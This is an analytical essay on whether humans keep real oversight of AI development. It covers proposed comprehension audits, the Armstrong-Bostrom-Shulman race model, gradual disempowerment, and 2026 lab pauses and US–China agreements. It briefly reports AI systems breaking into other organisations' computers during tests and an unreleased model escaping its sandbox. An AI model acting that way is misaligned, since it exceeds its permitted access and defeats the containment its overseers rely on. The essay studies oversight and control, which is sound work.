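A person can have the authority to stop a project without understanding it well enough to know when she should. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition behind Anthropic's 26% figure allows for this. When Claude "leads", a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", but the definition doesn't require her to understand what she approves. One Anthropic employee, who presumably had as much authority on bad days as on any other, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

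People's judgement may also weaken when they don't use it, as perhaps happened to the Polish doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

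An engineer may see that a training method rewards flattery but have no power to delay the release. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use, she has epistemic access but lacks causal power. The employee who approves work she can't follow has the opposite problem. A statement that "humans decide" covers only causal power.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test directly whether staff understand their work. Independent experts would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI to find and display documents but not to answer. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. They would not have to explain why the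 model itself behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the team's work until the team could show that it understood that work. After repeated failures, a whole unit could temporarily lose its authority to release anything.

The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share p of the work would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding at least one failure. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Finding one failure is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show which other teams have lost track of their work.

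No laboratory has yet shown that such audits work. Teams might rehearse their answers, though the auditors would give little notice and ask follow-up questions. The audits would still give an inspector evidence that is harder to fake than a signature, but they can't replace a decision about safety, because a team could fully understand a risk and release the model anyway.

The meetings themselves would take little time, about 130 hours in total if five people attended each of 17 audits in a quarter. The auditors' preparation would take longer, because they would have to know the work almost as well as the team does. For a company about to release a new model, however, the biggest drawback would be the delay after a failed audit, which its rivals would not face if they had no such audits.

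## Competition between laboratories and between states

A delay after a failed audit hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind and when it would lose more by coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation. It is the clearest statement of the argument that competition will lead developers to abandon precautions even when nobody wants that to happen.

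### A model of the race

In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

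A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A simple case illustrates Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of success and there is no risk. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%. Its AI then works nine times out of ten, so its chance of success is about 53.6%, up from 50%. The careful team's chance falls to 40.5%, so it has a reason to cut its safety too.

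The cuts continue until a further one would add as much risk as it is worth in speed. For a very small cut, the benefit is proportional to s × e / μ, where s is the current safety level, and the cost is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of teams. The two are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. In the example s is 0.5, so half of all victories end in disaster and each team's chance of success is 25%, half of what it was when both were careful. Neither team can improve its chance alone, because going back to full safety would lower it to 12.5%.

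Changing the numbers changes the risk a great deal:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

Halving the enmity removes the risk in this example, because a team now gets some value from a rival's safe success and no longer gains by taking risks to prevent it. Adding teams usually makes things worse. With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom suffers from the risk it has added to its own project. A higher μ helps because the outcome then depends more on ability than on skimping on safety.

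Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities usually increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second team, so the danger is greatest when the top two are close. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge in some cases, such as when enmity and μ are both low. AI companies publish test scores for their new models, which probably puts them closer to the last row of the table than to the rows in which nobody knows anything.

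Armstrong and colleagues write about safety precautions in general and do not discuss human review. Treating review as one of these precautions is an interpretation, and it holds only if review both slows a team down and reduces the risk. Review in name only takes a little time and does not reduce the risk, so a team could drop it without making anyone less safe. A review that catches mistakes early may save time, and competition would then be a reason to keep it.

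The model also assumes a race with a single finish. Real laboratories release new AI systems every few months, and a company can suffer from its own accidents long before anyone wins. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show how sensible people could end up taking a risk that all of them would have made sacrifices to avoid.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to the organisations that use AI. It runs roughly as follows:

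1. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI does more of this work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to those that don't.
3. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to object. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' work.
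4. Losses in one area weaken the defences in others, for instance when companies spend their profits from automation on lobbying against rules that would limit it.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

On this view, states face the same pressure. A government that relies on human officials and officers may fall behind one that gives more authority to AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare states that hand authority to AI with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

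They also describe how expecting automation can lead institutions to lose people before the software is ready. A health service that expects AI to read its scans may train fewer radiologists. Ten years later it will be short of radiologists, which will be a good reason to let the software read scans alone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, argues mainly that the convincing versions of this story either depend on AI systems that don't pursue what people want or leave some people in power. It argues that people would still own companies and land if wages disappeared, so the income would go to human owners. Another criticism in the notes is that the paper they discuss doesn't analyse how strong the competition would be. Only a few states and large AI companies lead the field, and their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier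 to reach and keep agreements. If AI systems reliably pursued human interests, keeping decisions away from them could also be a grave mistake.

The last objection is serious for anyone who wants to reserve a role for people. But someone would first have to show that the AI was reliable, and careful checking would probably remain slow and expensive. A company that released its system because it seemed fine would still beat one that waited for proof. And by the notes' own account, most people could still lose power to a small number of owners and officials, whose control would be little comfort to a patient who no longer has a human doctor.

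Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that speed up the loss of human influence but hardly any that would slow it, although people who see a threat to their work or their rights usually organise against it. California's nurses organised and won a law on clinical AI, but hospitals got it weakened, so the case gives some support to both the scenarios and the objection. But Jedlička also warns that people's reactions to the approach of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

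### What the laboratories did in 2026

The race argument had an unusually direct test in 2026, when several leading AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like the model's result when every team's capability is public, where the leading team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

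The American government has done little to take this pressure off the companies. In September, after the first of the disclosures, the Associated Press reported that leading AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

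Other events suggest that a laboratory can slow down despite competition. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In late September the company halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

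These decisions are only moderate evidence against the race argument. In the race model, carelessness does not hurt a team until the race is over, but OpenAI had already suffered publicly from its agents' behaviour, so it had a selfish reason to stop until it could control them. The August pause was also short, since OpenAI said it restarted its largest planned training run on the 28th. The shelved release probably cost more, because a finished model earns money and a rival can win the customers who would have bought it.

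A more telling case is Anthropic's decision on 30 November to postpone the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no safety incident caused the delay. The company first wanted better security and more confidence that the model would behave as intended. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Only eleven days earlier, Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion from investors who presumably hope for rapid growth.

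Even so, six weeks is a short time, and smaller research projects continued. Amodei said these would make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. Anthropic sells its models partly on a reputation for caution, so the announcement may have been good for business. Amodei also said that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

There are also signs of the cooperation that the critic of Kulveit and colleagues expects. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Within hours of Anthropic's November announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI's abilities should exceed those of people. Unlike the teams in the model, each company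 can see how the other responds before it goes further. But admitting evaluators slows a company down only if it has to act on what they find.

These pauses protected people's role in deciding when to train and release a model. We can learn much less from them about research inside the laboratories. AI took on more and more of that work during the year, and a pause in training does not necessarily give anyone more time to understand it.

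### The argument about China

Congress could in principle pass a law to end a race between American companies. The argument for speed is harder to dismiss in a race between the United States and China, which have no common legislature, because a country that insists on careful human review may lose the lead to one that doesn't.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay he rejected a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is strong enmity in the model's terms. But he announced a delay in the same essay, so he evidently thinks Anthropic can spend six weeks on safety without losing to China.

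Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and spends six weeks a year on extra review, while the rival spends none. If nothing else changes, the lead lasts six years. If the company is only three months ahead, it lasts two. A company can therefore keep its lead through a short delay even if a permanent one would eventually erase it, so the common claim that any slowdown gives China the lead is too strong.

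Officials and experts describe the US lead over China in AI differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, since chips are only one part of the contest. A lead of many years, however, would leave plenty of time for review.

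The argument also applies to fewer human roles than its supporters sometimes suggest. It covers work that determines how fast a country develops AI, such as directing research and approving training runs, but not clinical decisions such as prescribing, which China itself reserves for doctors.

### Promises between rivals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' official texts, which are nearly identical. Neither quoted passage limits what a laboratory may build or requires a person to approve anything.

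Even the incident channel needs institutions that may not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An AI agent that broke into a computer system in the other country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

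Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, the two rivals have kept a human role in the field where they have most reason to fear each other. Bessent argued that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", presumably because it binds both sides.

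The agreement's content is less certain than the headlines suggested. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" actions and operations, which would cover far fewer cases. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

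Under Bessent's narrower wording, no major operation should begin without human involvement. The promise requires a human decision at the start of an operation but leaves open how much human judgement goes into the rest. An officer could satisfy it by launching a thousand drones with one order and letting software choose every target, or by approving each target in five seconds, like the doctor with a queue of proposals.

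Xi and President Joe Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a single decision that a country would make very rarely, and its consequences could hardly be worse. Most people in either government would presumably want a person to make it even if the other side did not. The statement shows that rivals can agree to reserve a role for humans, but this role was relatively easy to agree on.

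Even there, a government that fears that an attack could kill its leaders within minutes may be tempted by a system that retaliates automatically, and it could install one secretly. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a person or a program decides to launch after a warning. The 2024 statement did not provide for inspections, so each side has to rely on the other's word and the other's interest in avoiding an accidental war.

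An agreement about AI research would be even harder to reach, because a laboratory makes thousands of research decisions a week and may gain a little speed from each one it hands to software. Neither government has a comparable reason to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons.

### What could change the incentives

A rule that applies to all competitors is the most direct remedy. In the example with two teams, requiring full safety would raise each team's chance of success from 25% to 50%, so both ought to support it. Amodei wants a similar rule, a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks of a model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could block a release. A company that already employs hundreds of safety staff would find such a law easier to obey than a small rival would, so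 its support is partly self-interested. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gives legislators a reason to look closely at the details.

Nobody has yet tested a binding rule of this kind on a race between leading laboratories. The White House accord is voluntary, and the EU postponed its duty of human oversight before anyone had to comply with it. An American law would also not end the rivalry with China.

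A rule needs verification because the parties are still tempted to cheat after they agree to it. In the example, a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.9 would still raise its chance of success to 53.6%. Amodei's proposed evaluators would have much the same access as employees, so they could see whether a safety review affected a decision. They could check human review in particular by questioning staff about their work, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

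In the model, knowing one another's capabilities can make competitors less careful, so evaluators should report whether a company is following the rules without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can keep rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI are too recent to show whether evaluators can avoid both problems. Verification between the United States and China has barely begun, since the planned channel depends on each government reporting its own side's incidents.

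Liability gives each company its own incentive to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Suppose instead that the team that causes it must also pay a penalty as large as the value of a success. In the two-team example, both teams then choose full safety without any agreement. With a penalty half that size, they settle at a safety level of about 0.83, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 17%.

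A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability would do most to prevent harms that a court can price, such as a break-in at another firm, and much less to prevent a catastrophe that also destroyed the company. Lawsuits are also slow. The case over UnitedHealth's algorithm concerns a much simpler question, yet it was still at the evidence stage three years after the insurer's critics first sued. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model next month may give little weight to a judgment that could be years away.

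A secure lead would let the company or country in front slow down without being overtaken. This idea underlies Anthropic's February policy and is one argument for American restrictions on chip exports. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened these restrictions to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

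Because of that reaction, a measure that lengthens the lead may also increase the enmity. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by its enmity. In an invented example, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.8. If export controls raised the lead to 0.5 but the enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to about 0.63, so the leader would be less careful despite being further ahead. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between governments, but the example shows why a longer lead does not necessarily mean more time for human review.

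A company or country with a secure lead would also have to choose to use the time for review rather than to get further ahead. Anthropic's delay is a small example of that choice. Amodei has said the delay will last beyond January if the security work isn't finished by then. An extension would be a better test of how much time the company is willing to give up.
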